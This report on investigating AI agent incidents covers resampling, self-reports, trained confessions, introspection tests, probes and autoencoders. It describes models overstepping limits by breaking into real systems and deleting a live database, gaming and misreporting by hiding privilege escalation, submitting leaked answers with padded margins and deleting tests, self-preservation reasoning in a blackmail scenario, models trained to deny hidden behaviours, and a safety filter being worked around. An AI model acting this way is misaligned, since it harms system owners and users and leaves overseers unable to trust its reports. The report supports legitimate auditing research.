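Opus 4.7's actions needed a different explanation. It had mistaken a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name. In follow-up questions, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. Evidence that the company was real did not change its actions, but evidence that the model lacked permission changed them a lot. The model considered permission unprompted in only 1.5% of re-runs. When Anthropic asked who had granted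 permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

Anthropic studied the fourth incident in less depth. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software kept the model running. It tried to give up seven more times, and meanwhile it broke into an outside party's machine.

### Signs inside the models

Anthropic used two tools to look for differences between the models' activations and their words. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word, such as "perhaps". Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in a paragraph, but part of the description may be made up.

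The template lens showed signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable text. The autoencoder descriptions suggested this uncertainty more clearly. For 44 of the 234 actions at which the model explicitly referred to a simulation, the description indicated that the environment was real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that it was simulated.

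The autoencoders also described 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers, or only 4%, as rationalisations. Anthropic notes that this may be innocent, because a model writing an argument for continuing will naturally produce activations that a tool describes as building a justification. For the research model, Anthropic found a stable signal of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on. It found no reliable signal in answers in which the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped.

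Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. The main evidence for biased reasoning comes from the fresh copies and the edited transcripts.

### Rebuilding the incident from the start

Anthropic placed newer models at the decisive points in the old transcripts to see whether they would have behaved better. At action 67 of the Mythos 5 run, Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of continuations and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 15%, while Claude Opus 5 never went ahead on the next turn. But Opus 5 almost always went ahead at the equivalent point in the research model's transcript.

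These comparisons are less fair than they look, because each new model started from a history that another model had written, and might never have reached that point itself. The figures also depend on what the investigators count. Mythos 5 "went ahead" in about 77% of continuations here. In the earlier experiment, which started from the same action, ran for five turns and used a different measure, it acted outside its test environment in about 45%. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates that its AI graders produce.

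A further test ran each model from the beginning in simulated exercises. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The AI system that ran the exercises was trying to provoke misconduct, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

In every run with severe harm, the model had written that its surroundings, or the people in them, were fake, and this time they were. A model may behave badly in a reconstruction because it recognises one, in which case the result is weak evidence of how it would treat real people. It may also behave well for the same reason, if it has learned to recognise such scenarios as tests. Investigators can make the reconstruction more convincing, but messages from supposed colleagues may still read as though an AI wrote them, as they did in some of Anthropic's exercises.

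The reconstructions gave Anthropic some evidence about training. None of the released models it tested carried out a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to exploit faulty rewards did so in 38% of runs. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic had also left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, because it suspected, on weak evidence, that they made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake.

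To test whether exercises missing from training had contributed to biased reasoning in Mythos 5, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from midway through training and continued with a wider set of exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, the resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The missing exercises probably contributed, but Anthropic found no single root cause.

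### Testing a stated reason sentence by sentence

Resampling can also test whether a reason that a model wrote down affected what it did. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company's technology chief is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmail him and, as they do so, write sentences about their own survival, which a reader could take as the motive.

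In one study, researchers took 20 transcripts ending in blackmail from each of four models. For each sentence of reasoning, they kept everything before it and generated 100 new continuations. A model often brings a deleted idea back a few sentences later, which can hide the idea's effect. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed away. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, fewer than any other kind.

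Researchers measured a sentence's effect by how much the distribution of outcomes changed when its content was completely absent. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. For sentences about self-preservation, it was about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model had been choosing blackmail about half the time, that would be a shift of only two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects.

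Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival was probably more a justification than a cause. They leave open whether the models were protecting themselves, because a motive can influence a model without appearing in its text.

Researchers have compared ways of editing a model's reasoning in a scenario where it could choose blackmail. Sentences written by hand, or copied from another model or transcript, usually had little effect on that choice. Sentences that the same model had produced at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A handwritten sentence may sound out of place, and the model may ignore or correct it. An auditor who inserts "I should check whether I have permission" and sees no change could therefore underestimate how much that thought would matter if the model had produced it itself. It is safer to generate many continuations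 and select those in which the model raises the question unprompted.

A further experiment helps explain how reasoning can be biased without containing an obvious lie. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and chose 40 cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then put the opening sentences of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single step accounting for most of the error. An investigator looking for the sentence where Mythos 5's reasoning went wrong might likewise find only a long series of slightly biased judgements.

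This kind of analysis takes a lot of computation. Testing one edit to each of 80 sentences of reasoning, with 100 continuations per sentence, requires 8,000 continuations. In a run with thousands of actions, investigators can do this at only a few points, and their choice of points reflects what they already suspect.

### From a changed rate to a motive

Resampling can show that a piece of text influenced the agent, but several motives may predict the same change.

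The banner that forbade access cut Opus 4.7's actions against the real company from 69% to 23%. This could be because the model cared about the company's permission, expected a penalty for breaking an explicit rule, or had learned to back away from pages with such warnings.

Investigators can design further edits for which the explanations predict different behavior. For example, two versions of the banner could both forbid access, with one adding that nobody monitors the site and the other that staff review every visit. If the model stays away only in the second case, fear of detection becomes the better explanation. If it stays away equally often in both, that explanation loses support, but the investigators still can't tell respect for permission from a habit of obeying banners. To separate those two, they could convey the refusal without a banner, such as in an old email from the company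 that the model finds among its files.

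## The system's own account of what it did

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a tech entrepreneur who was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reports that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the project was under a freeze that should have prevented any changes. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it answered that it had run commands without permission, had panicked when its queries returned nothing, and had ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked.

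Each part of this account needs different evidence. The command log can show what the agent ran, and the conversation can show whether Lemkin had told it to wait, but no log can confirm that the agent panicked. The statement about recovery concerned Replit's product, about which the agent had no more information than anyone who had read the manual. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes.

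An agent can be wrong about the damage it caused even when it has no reason to lie. The false statement made this agent look worse, and people tend to believe damaging admissions. Having just confessed to a "catastrophic failure", the agent seemed to have no reason to exaggerate it. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the claim.

### During the act, afterwards, and from a fresh copy

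A self-report is anything a system says about its own beliefs, motives, instructions or condition. Its value depends partly on what information the model could access when writing it. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them when producing later tokens.

A model that writes out its reasoning as it works reads that reasoning when choosing what to do next, so the reasoning can help cause the action. The reasoning can also leave out other things that influenced the model.

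When the model answers a question later in the same run, it still has the stored results of its earlier computation. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these could give it access even to reasoning it never wrote down. *Latent Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that models can use them. The researchers altered a model's activations only during the first turn of a conversation and found signs of the alteration in its later answers. However, by the time it is questioned, the model has also seen the consequences of its actions and the wording of the question, and it may fit its account to both. If the scaffolding has compacted the context by then, the model has only a summary to go on.

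A fresh copy that reads the transcript as a document never had those intermediate results, so it can infer a plausible motive but can't recall one. If fresh copies give the same explanation as the original agent, the original may have inferred it from the transcript too.

Investigators can also reload the saved context and question the same model version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The model then recomputes nearly the same intermediate results, so a delay of weeks matters little. It is unclear whether this gives investigators better answers. Barak and colleagues say they don't yet know whether a model confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's.

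What a model writes while reasoning can contradict what it tells the user. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes 13 models trained at AISI to reason openly about a hidden behaviour and deny it in their answers. One had learned to believe that its user was female. When it translated a sentence into French, it chose feminine endings and gave the user's gender as the reason. When the user asked whether it believed she was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, then replied that it had no information. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the results show that such contradictions are possible, but not how common they are.

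### Detecting a planted thought

An AI system's report about its own internal state may be accurate only because the system guessed well. The report counts as introspection only if the state it describes caused it. To test for that, researchers need to know the state independently of what the system says about it.

To test whether a Claude model could report its own internal state, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created the state himself. He recorded the model's activations as it read a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference served as the model's representation of bread. He then added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it reported the injection before mentioning the word, and then named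 the concept. Otherwise it might have inferred the injection from the fact that it kept talking about bread.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and point in the network. None of the released models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, which puts the true rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

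The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it appeared to recognise the concept in 2 of 50 answers. Its successful answers also contained details that he could not verify and suspects it made up. After he injected the concept "constellations", for example, it described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in its processing.

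Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns whether a model intended its output. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model had apparently used those activations to determine whether the output was its own. This also shows that someone who can interfere with a model's activations can get it to claim an act it never chose.

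Others have since found the effect in models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Google's Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts.

| Version of Gemma3-27B | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Standard assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

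The untrained version answered yes about equally often with or without an injection, so its answers carried no information. The last row suggests that training a model to refuse, which may include teaching it to deny having thoughts, also suppresses some accurate reports. Even the version in that row named the right concept in only 24.1% of trials with an injection.

The results of introspection tests depend heavily on wording. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found some introspection that its controls could not explain, but it describes the test as highly sensitive to the prompt. *Latent Introspection* found that giving models a document on how their introspection might work helped one model but cut another's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Two auditors who word a question differently could therefore get opposite answers from a model in the same state.

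Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no introspection in eight downloadable models with up to 15 billion parameters. Across 78,000 measurements, their answers about whether he had altered their computation were no better than guessing. Yet a simple classifier reading the activations of two of the models could tell with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so those activations contained information that the models did not report. A model that he trained to report such changes was right on all 100 altered trials and all 100 unaltered ones.

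Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since most of the positive results come from larger models. The studies also altered different parts of the network at different strengths. Even if a model can notice a planted word, that is weak evidence that it would know why it broke into a server.

### Describing one's own tendencies

Auditors usually care more about lasting dispositions than momentary states. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, without describing it. The models trained on risky gambles then described themselves as risk-seeking. Some models could also identify that they had a backdoor, although by default they could not state its trigger.

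Whether a model can describe a disposition seems to depend on how the model acquired it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) examines versions of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had given hidden habits, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests. Versions that had learned a habit from documents describing it readily reported it, but those that had learned from transcripts showing the habit in action rarely did, even before being trained to keep it secret. Reward training probably resembles the transcripts more, because it also works through examples of behaviour. An auditor should therefore not assume that a model can describe a disposition it acquired through reward training.

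Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. In one, they measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each exam subject when a user objected, and asked the model to predict those rates. They scored predictions by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
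|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model, predicting what AI agents in general would do on those questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves on those questions | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI in general, and less well than other models' answers about themselves. Larger models were no better at predicting their own behaviour. The one reliable effect of asking about "you" was that models understated their harmful behaviour.

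Blandfort and Pawar's work challenges *Looking Inward* (2024), which had reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. They also found that such training could improve a model's predictions of the behaviour it covered. But the training changed that behaviour too, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before it.

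METR's list of questions for a thorough investigation includes whether the agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. This evidence suggests that the agent's answer would mostly reflect its beliefs about how AI systems behave.

### Causes that never reach the text

Models can give false explanations of how they did even simple sums. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the approximate size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to add and to explain addition separately, so its explanation did not have to match its method.

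*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out things that influenced their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

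Models also give unfaithful reasoning when no artificial hints are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used pairs of questions that can't both be correctly answered yes. A model might say yes when asked whether one film is longer than another, then yes again with the films swapped, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason. Researchers can also test whether a model depended on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces this method to earlier work on Claude.

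These tests may overstate the problem for agents. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but a break-in that takes hundreds of steps requires a plan, which the model usually has to write somewhere. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were full of such plans, though a model can more easily omit its reason for adopting a plan than the plan itself.

Psychologists have found the same gap in people. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they chose on quality, and none mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their judgements with a general theory of what would cause them, so an outsider with the same theory gives the same explanation. Blandfort and Pawar's models appear to explain themselves in much the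 same way.

The comparison with people is imperfect. Nisbett and Wilson were writing about the causes of judgements, and accepted that people know a good deal about their current thoughts and plans. A model may lack even that knowledge, since it could have learned to talk about its thoughts by imitating human writing. But models are easier to test. Researchers can place a chosen thought in a model, as Lindsey did with Claude, and can rerun the model from the same starting point a hundred times, neither of which is possible with a person.

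An agent's written reasoning can still give investigators a clear lead. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents had exploited them. In 59.3% of the runs, the agent's own text identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. But in 42.7% of the 681 runs, the agent described the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy, so an investigator who searched only for expressions of guilt would have missed those runs.

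An agent can also persuade itself that a claim it knew was false is true. *Trilemma* (2026) had agents act as employees who had to balance honesty against confidentiality and their own goals. An AI judge found 20 agents that had acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false and then made it. Eighteen had first reasoned away their doubts, and 12 of those ended up treating the claim as true. If an investigator later questioned one of those 12, it might repeat the claim without any sign of lying. Mythos 5 similarly persuaded itself that the real internet was a simulation. In such cases, the agent's early reasoning is better evidence than its later answers.

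AI systems sometimes disclose their failures. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model 36 coding tasks that it could not complete honestly, and the model never concealed this in its reports. This result is consistent with a concealment rate of up to 8%, and the tasks were simple.

### General and specific questions

Whether a model discloses a problem depends a lot on what the investigator asks. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave 100 logs to GPT-5.6 Sol. In each log, an agent had sent a broad query that never returned, and the log ended with a user's question that only the missing data could answer. The model had not taken the logged actions itself, so, like a fresh copy reading a transcript, it had no misconduct of its own to hide.

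Rocchia tried several ways of asking for the report, and an AI judge sorted the answers.

| Request | Left out the problem | Mentioned it but answered from old data | Said it could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log alone | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| With "Be honest in your response" | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| With a form that had a section for unresolved matters | 70 | 26 | 4 |

The last column is unreliable, because Rocchia agreed with the judge on only 11 of the 15 answers he checked there. The form added nothing to the written answer, because the model reported the problem in the form for 30 logs and also mentioned it in all 30 accompanying answers. For the other 70 logs, it reported in the form that nothing remained open.

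But when Rocchia asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs he tried. It could find the problem but did not report it without being asked. An auditor who gives an agent a general incident form may therefore get a neat report that omits the main fact.

Specific questions may lead a model to report problems that didn't happen. All 110 of those logs had missing data, so the check doesn't measure how often the model would have said yes about a complete log. Auditors can test this by asking the same question about a matched log from a run without the problem. If the system reports the problem in both, its answer is little evidence that the problem occurred.

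### Training a model to confess

In 2025, OpenAI introduced a method for training models to report their own failures. After the main answer, the developer asks for a confession in which the model lists what a good answer should have achieved, reports whether it achieved each item, and notes any uncertainties. An AI judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer.

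Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way for a model to earn the second reward, which is for its confession. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Cheating earns more reward on average. A false confession might also have a 50% chance of fooling its judge. But a confession that shows how the model cheated is easy to write and check, and is likely to succeed more than half the time.

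In one experiment, OpenAI asked a model for text with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words and used a weak judge model that was bad at counting to grade the answers. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the main answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, approaching 100%, even though the same weak judge graded them.

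In later tests, training also made models more likely to say that bad behaviour had caused them to fail an objective. Before training, they had often said they were unsure whether it had happened. However, models are more likely to give a wrong confession when they were confused than when they misbehaved on purpose, and they may not mention a problem that nobody asked about. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the results appeared to get worse with training, but most of the misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted to giving wrong answers without saying that it did so to stay below a score that would have blocked its release.

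OpenAI chose these tests to provoke bad behaviour in the main answer, and they put no particular pressure on the model to lie about it afterwards. A blogger, abhishuoza, added that pressure in a small reproduction with the model Qwen3-8B. The model's confessions stayed honest when a system prompt warned that failed answers would count against it. When the prompt told the model to claim full compliance whatever the truth, honest confessions fell to about 3% of failed cases. This should worry auditors, because an attacker who plants a hidden instruction can easily add a line telling the system to deny it.

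In the same reproduction, most of the false confessions disappeared when abhishuoza made untrained models number every word before confessing. These confessions were mistakes, made because the models had not counted the words, rather than attempts to hide the count.

In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), also at OpenAI, gave agents a tool for reporting their own covert actions and trained them to use it. For GPT-4.1, the share of attacks that succeeded without detection fell from 56% to 6%. Because the agent reports during the run, investigators have a timestamped entry to compare with the other logs.

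### What a denial is worth

Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a system is compromised, for example by a hidden instruction. They ask whether it is, and it answers, "I am clean." In this invented example, a clean system gives that answer 99% of the time and a compromised one 95% of the time. Among 1,000 such systems, the answers would be as follows.

| | Says "I am clean" | Admits a problem | Total |
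|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Clean | 792 | 8 | 800 |
| Total | 982 | 18 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system is compromised once it has denied it:

P(compromised | denial) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.982 ≈ 19.3%

The denial lowers the probability only from 20% to 19.3%, because both kinds of system give it almost equally often. A more emphatic denial is no better as evidence if both would be equally emphatic. Asking again doesn't help much either. Ten independent denials would lower the probability to about 14%, and ten answers from the same model are far from independent.

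An admission gives the investigators more information. Of the 18 systems that admit a problem, 10 are compromised, so an admission raises the probability that a system is compromised to 56%. The size of that increase depends mostly on how often clean systems confess falsely, which Prasanna and colleagues measured. Their secret-keeping models admitted their habits in 22% of answers to a direct question. For 12 of the 14 habits, a control model with no planted habit gave matching answers at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, encouraging emotional bonds and promoting itself, the rate was 16.5% each. When pressed to name a hidden goal, the control model often invented one about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer.

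With the same 20% starting point and a 22% admission rate, an admission would raise the probability that the model has the habit to about 79% for most of the habits but only 25% for those two. A model with none of the habits that made up a confession would say it wanted more user engagement.

### Details that investigators can check

An admission is much more useful if it includes something investigators can check. Suppose each of the 18 systems says where its hidden instruction is, such as line 40 of a particular settings file, and half of the 10 compromised systems are right. The 8 clean systems have no hidden instruction, so investigators find nothing at the locations those systems gave.

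The investigators open the files and find the instruction in 5 cases. The file is then the evidence, so they don't have to trust the system, and it doesn't matter whether the system introspected, remembered reading the file or guessed. In the other 13 cases they find nothing, but 5 of those systems (38%) are compromised anyway, so a false lead doesn't clear the system.

If investigators find the instruction in a file, they should check the file's history in storage the agent can't change, because an agent that can write to the file might have added the text after it was questioned. The text might also be genuine but have had no effect on what the agent did, which investigators can check by resampling with and without it. A backdoor can't be found by reading a file, but if a model's answers include a possible trigger phrase, investigators can test the phrase in the same way.

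Claims about actions are usually the easiest to check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a report can misdescribe what an agent saw or made even when the task succeeded. It cites a recommendation to link such reports to command traces, records of file changes and checks of the system itself. In the Replit case, attempting a rollback, preferably on a copy, was enough to check the claim about recovery.

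Resampling can also test a stated motive. Replit's agent said it had panicked because its queries came back empty, and the empty results should be in the log. Investigators could resample from that moment in a simulated copy of the project, with and without the expected rows. If the agent deletes the database just as often when the rows are there, the empty results didn't cause the deletion.

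## Measurements of the system's internal state

Ferrara found that a model's activations can contain information that its answers leave out. To measure activations, investigators need either the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or an operator willing to run the analysis for them, because a customer who can only exchange text with a model can't see its activations.

### A probe, worked by hand

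The classifier in Ferrara's experiment was a probe, which researchers train to recognise one property in a model's activations. Without changing the model, they run it on texts they have labelled, record the activations, and look for a pattern that separates the labelled groups.

Suppose investigators want to know whether an agent was hiding a mistake when it wrote its final report. They collect texts in which an assistant hides a mistake, and matched texts in which it admits the same mistake. The model in this invented example produces two numbers for each token, though a real model produces thousands.

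| Text | First number | Second number | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides mistake A | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Hides mistake B | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Admits mistake A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Admits mistake B | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent's report from the incident | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| News story about a cover-up | 4 | 2 | 10 |

The average activation is (5, 2) for the texts that hide a mistake and (2, 3) for those that admit one. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, −1), so the probe scores a text by multiplying the first number of its activation by three and then subtracting the second number. The two averages score 13 and 3, and the investigators set the threshold halfway between them, at 8. The agent's report scores 11, so the probe classifies it as concealment.

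However, the news story scores 10, even though the model was only reading it. The probe seems to respond at least partly to concealment as a topic. The investigators could add such stories to the training texts as examples in which the model conceals nothing, but they can do this only for the confusions they think of.

A probe that passes these checks shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, investigators can change the activation while the model runs, which is called steering. Lindsey used steering to inject the concept of bread. Here, subtracting (3, −1) from the report's activation gives (2, 5), which scores 1. The investigators resample the report many times with and without the change. If the agent admits its mistake more often with the change, and an equally large change in a random direction has no such effect, the pattern plays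 a causal role.

### Features and their labels

Unlike a probe, which finds only what somebody thought to label, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels at the start. It is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild each activation from a few features, chosen from a large dictionary that the network learns. Each feature is a direction in the activations, like (3, −1) above. Training penalizes the use of too many features at once, which keeps the description of each activation short.

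This training does not require the features to make sense to people. Afterwards, a person or another model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and labels it with what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain why such a label is only a hypothesis. Researchers check a label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text, but a label can pass this test by describing something that tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to. A feature labelled "concealment" might respond to code that deletes files, and the two would be hard to tell apart in a collection of malware.

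Intervening on a feature is a better test of whether its label is right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature they had labelled "Texas" became active before Claude answered "Austin". When they suppressed it and put in a feature for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably not have had that effect if the label had been wrong. Šekrst and Geld point out a weakness in this example, which is that the features came from a substitute network built to imitate Claude, but the researchers saw the effect in Claude's own answers. The method also takes a lot of work for each prompt.

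### Descriptions in ordinary English

Anthropic's September assessment of its break-ins used natural language autoencoders to put activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the tool in May. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the company trains the two together to make the rebuilt activation as similar as possible to the original.

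Researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

Šekrst and Geld report values of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. A value of 0.7 means the error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor ignored the description and always guessed the average.

A description can identify an activation without being true. Suppose the verbalizer, which describes activations in words, wrote "a courtroom drama" whenever the model was hiding something. If the reconstructor, which rebuilds activations from those descriptions, learned what the phrase stood for, the reconstruction would score very well, but the description would badly mislead an investigator. Anthropic reduces this risk by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then penalising it for drifting from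 their style. This keeps the descriptions readable but can't make them accurate.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the text the model is reading, at a rate that does not fall with training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the tool on auditing tasks, such as catching a model that had silently fabricated something. Performance improved on every task early in training, but long training could worsen it on some. Bazzani and Mossing also developed changes that reduce the number of false claims.

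Researchers can test a verbalizer's description of an activation by editing it. In one case, the description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, they changed a description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's choices changed too. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but argue that it doesn't show the model held a belief about rewards, because the edit may have worked like a new instruction.

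A description of a system's internal state can also provide a lead. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes behaved as if an English-speaking user were Russian. The descriptions also suggested that the model was treating the user as Russian, which led researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not. After finding those examples, the researchers no longer had to rely on the descriptions.

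### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used all of these methods for the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) that it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. During training, the company regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those on which a worrying feature was more active than on 99% of a comparison set. This threshold flags about one transcript in 100 for each feature even if nothing is wrong. The company therefore discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and staff reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

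The card describes two cover-ups in detail, both by early versions of the model. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards and added a comment saying this would keep later file comparisons clean. The features active while it did this included ones Anthropic had labelled as strategic manipulation and as concealed or deceptive actions. The verbalizer's output described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

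Anthropic concedes that the comment could be true, since programmers do clean up after themselves. The activations make concealment more likely, but the features might have been responding to the code, because a program that gains extra privileges and then disables itself looks like malware whatever its author intended. Anthropic describes no steering experiment for this episode. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* takes the measurements to suggest that the model knowingly broke the rules and then lied about it, but the measurements alone don't support a conclusion that strong.

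In the second cover-up, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its overly broad search returned the answer anyway. The model submitted it without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". The model wrote that phrase in its reasoning, so the transcript alone is good evidence of concealment. The activations are more useful for working out how it got the answer. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the exposure was an accident. Features linked to cheating became active only after the answer appeared.

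A missing signal is weaker evidence than an active one, because the autoencoder may not have learned the relevant feature. In another episode, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify the tests, and didn't mention the deletion in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but no feature for awareness of a grader was active. Anthropic suspects its autoencoder was too small to have learned one. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader influenced the deletion.

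Features and verbalizer descriptions can also differ on whether a model appears to believe it is doing something wrong. In one case, a safety filter had blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned to leave a place in the script where the user could add the setting. Features for secrecy and evasion became active, although the text mentioned neither, but the verbalizer's descriptions indicated that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. An auditor who had only the features might have mistakenly concluded that the model held that belief.

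### What steering revealed

Anthropic's steering experiments also show that an active feature may restrain the behaviour its label describes. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for login credentials it had not been given, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic weakened the feature, the model did the task by ordinary means and didn't consider the search. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused.

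In some other settings, moderately strengthening a feature increased misconduct, and strengthening it further led to refusals. Anthropic attributes this to such features representing both the forbidden act and disapproval of it. An auditor who tried only one strength could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the feature's role.

The evidence is stronger when measurement and steering point to the same conclusion. Anthropic took transcripts in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep, cut them off just before the act, and had the model generate new continuations. It steered the model with internal patterns taken from stories about characters feeling particular emotions. Patterns for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while patterns for frustration and paranoia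 had the opposite effects. In transcripts without steering, positive emotion patterns were also more active before destructive acts than before comparable harmless steps. Anthropic does not treat such measurements as evidence that the model feels anything.

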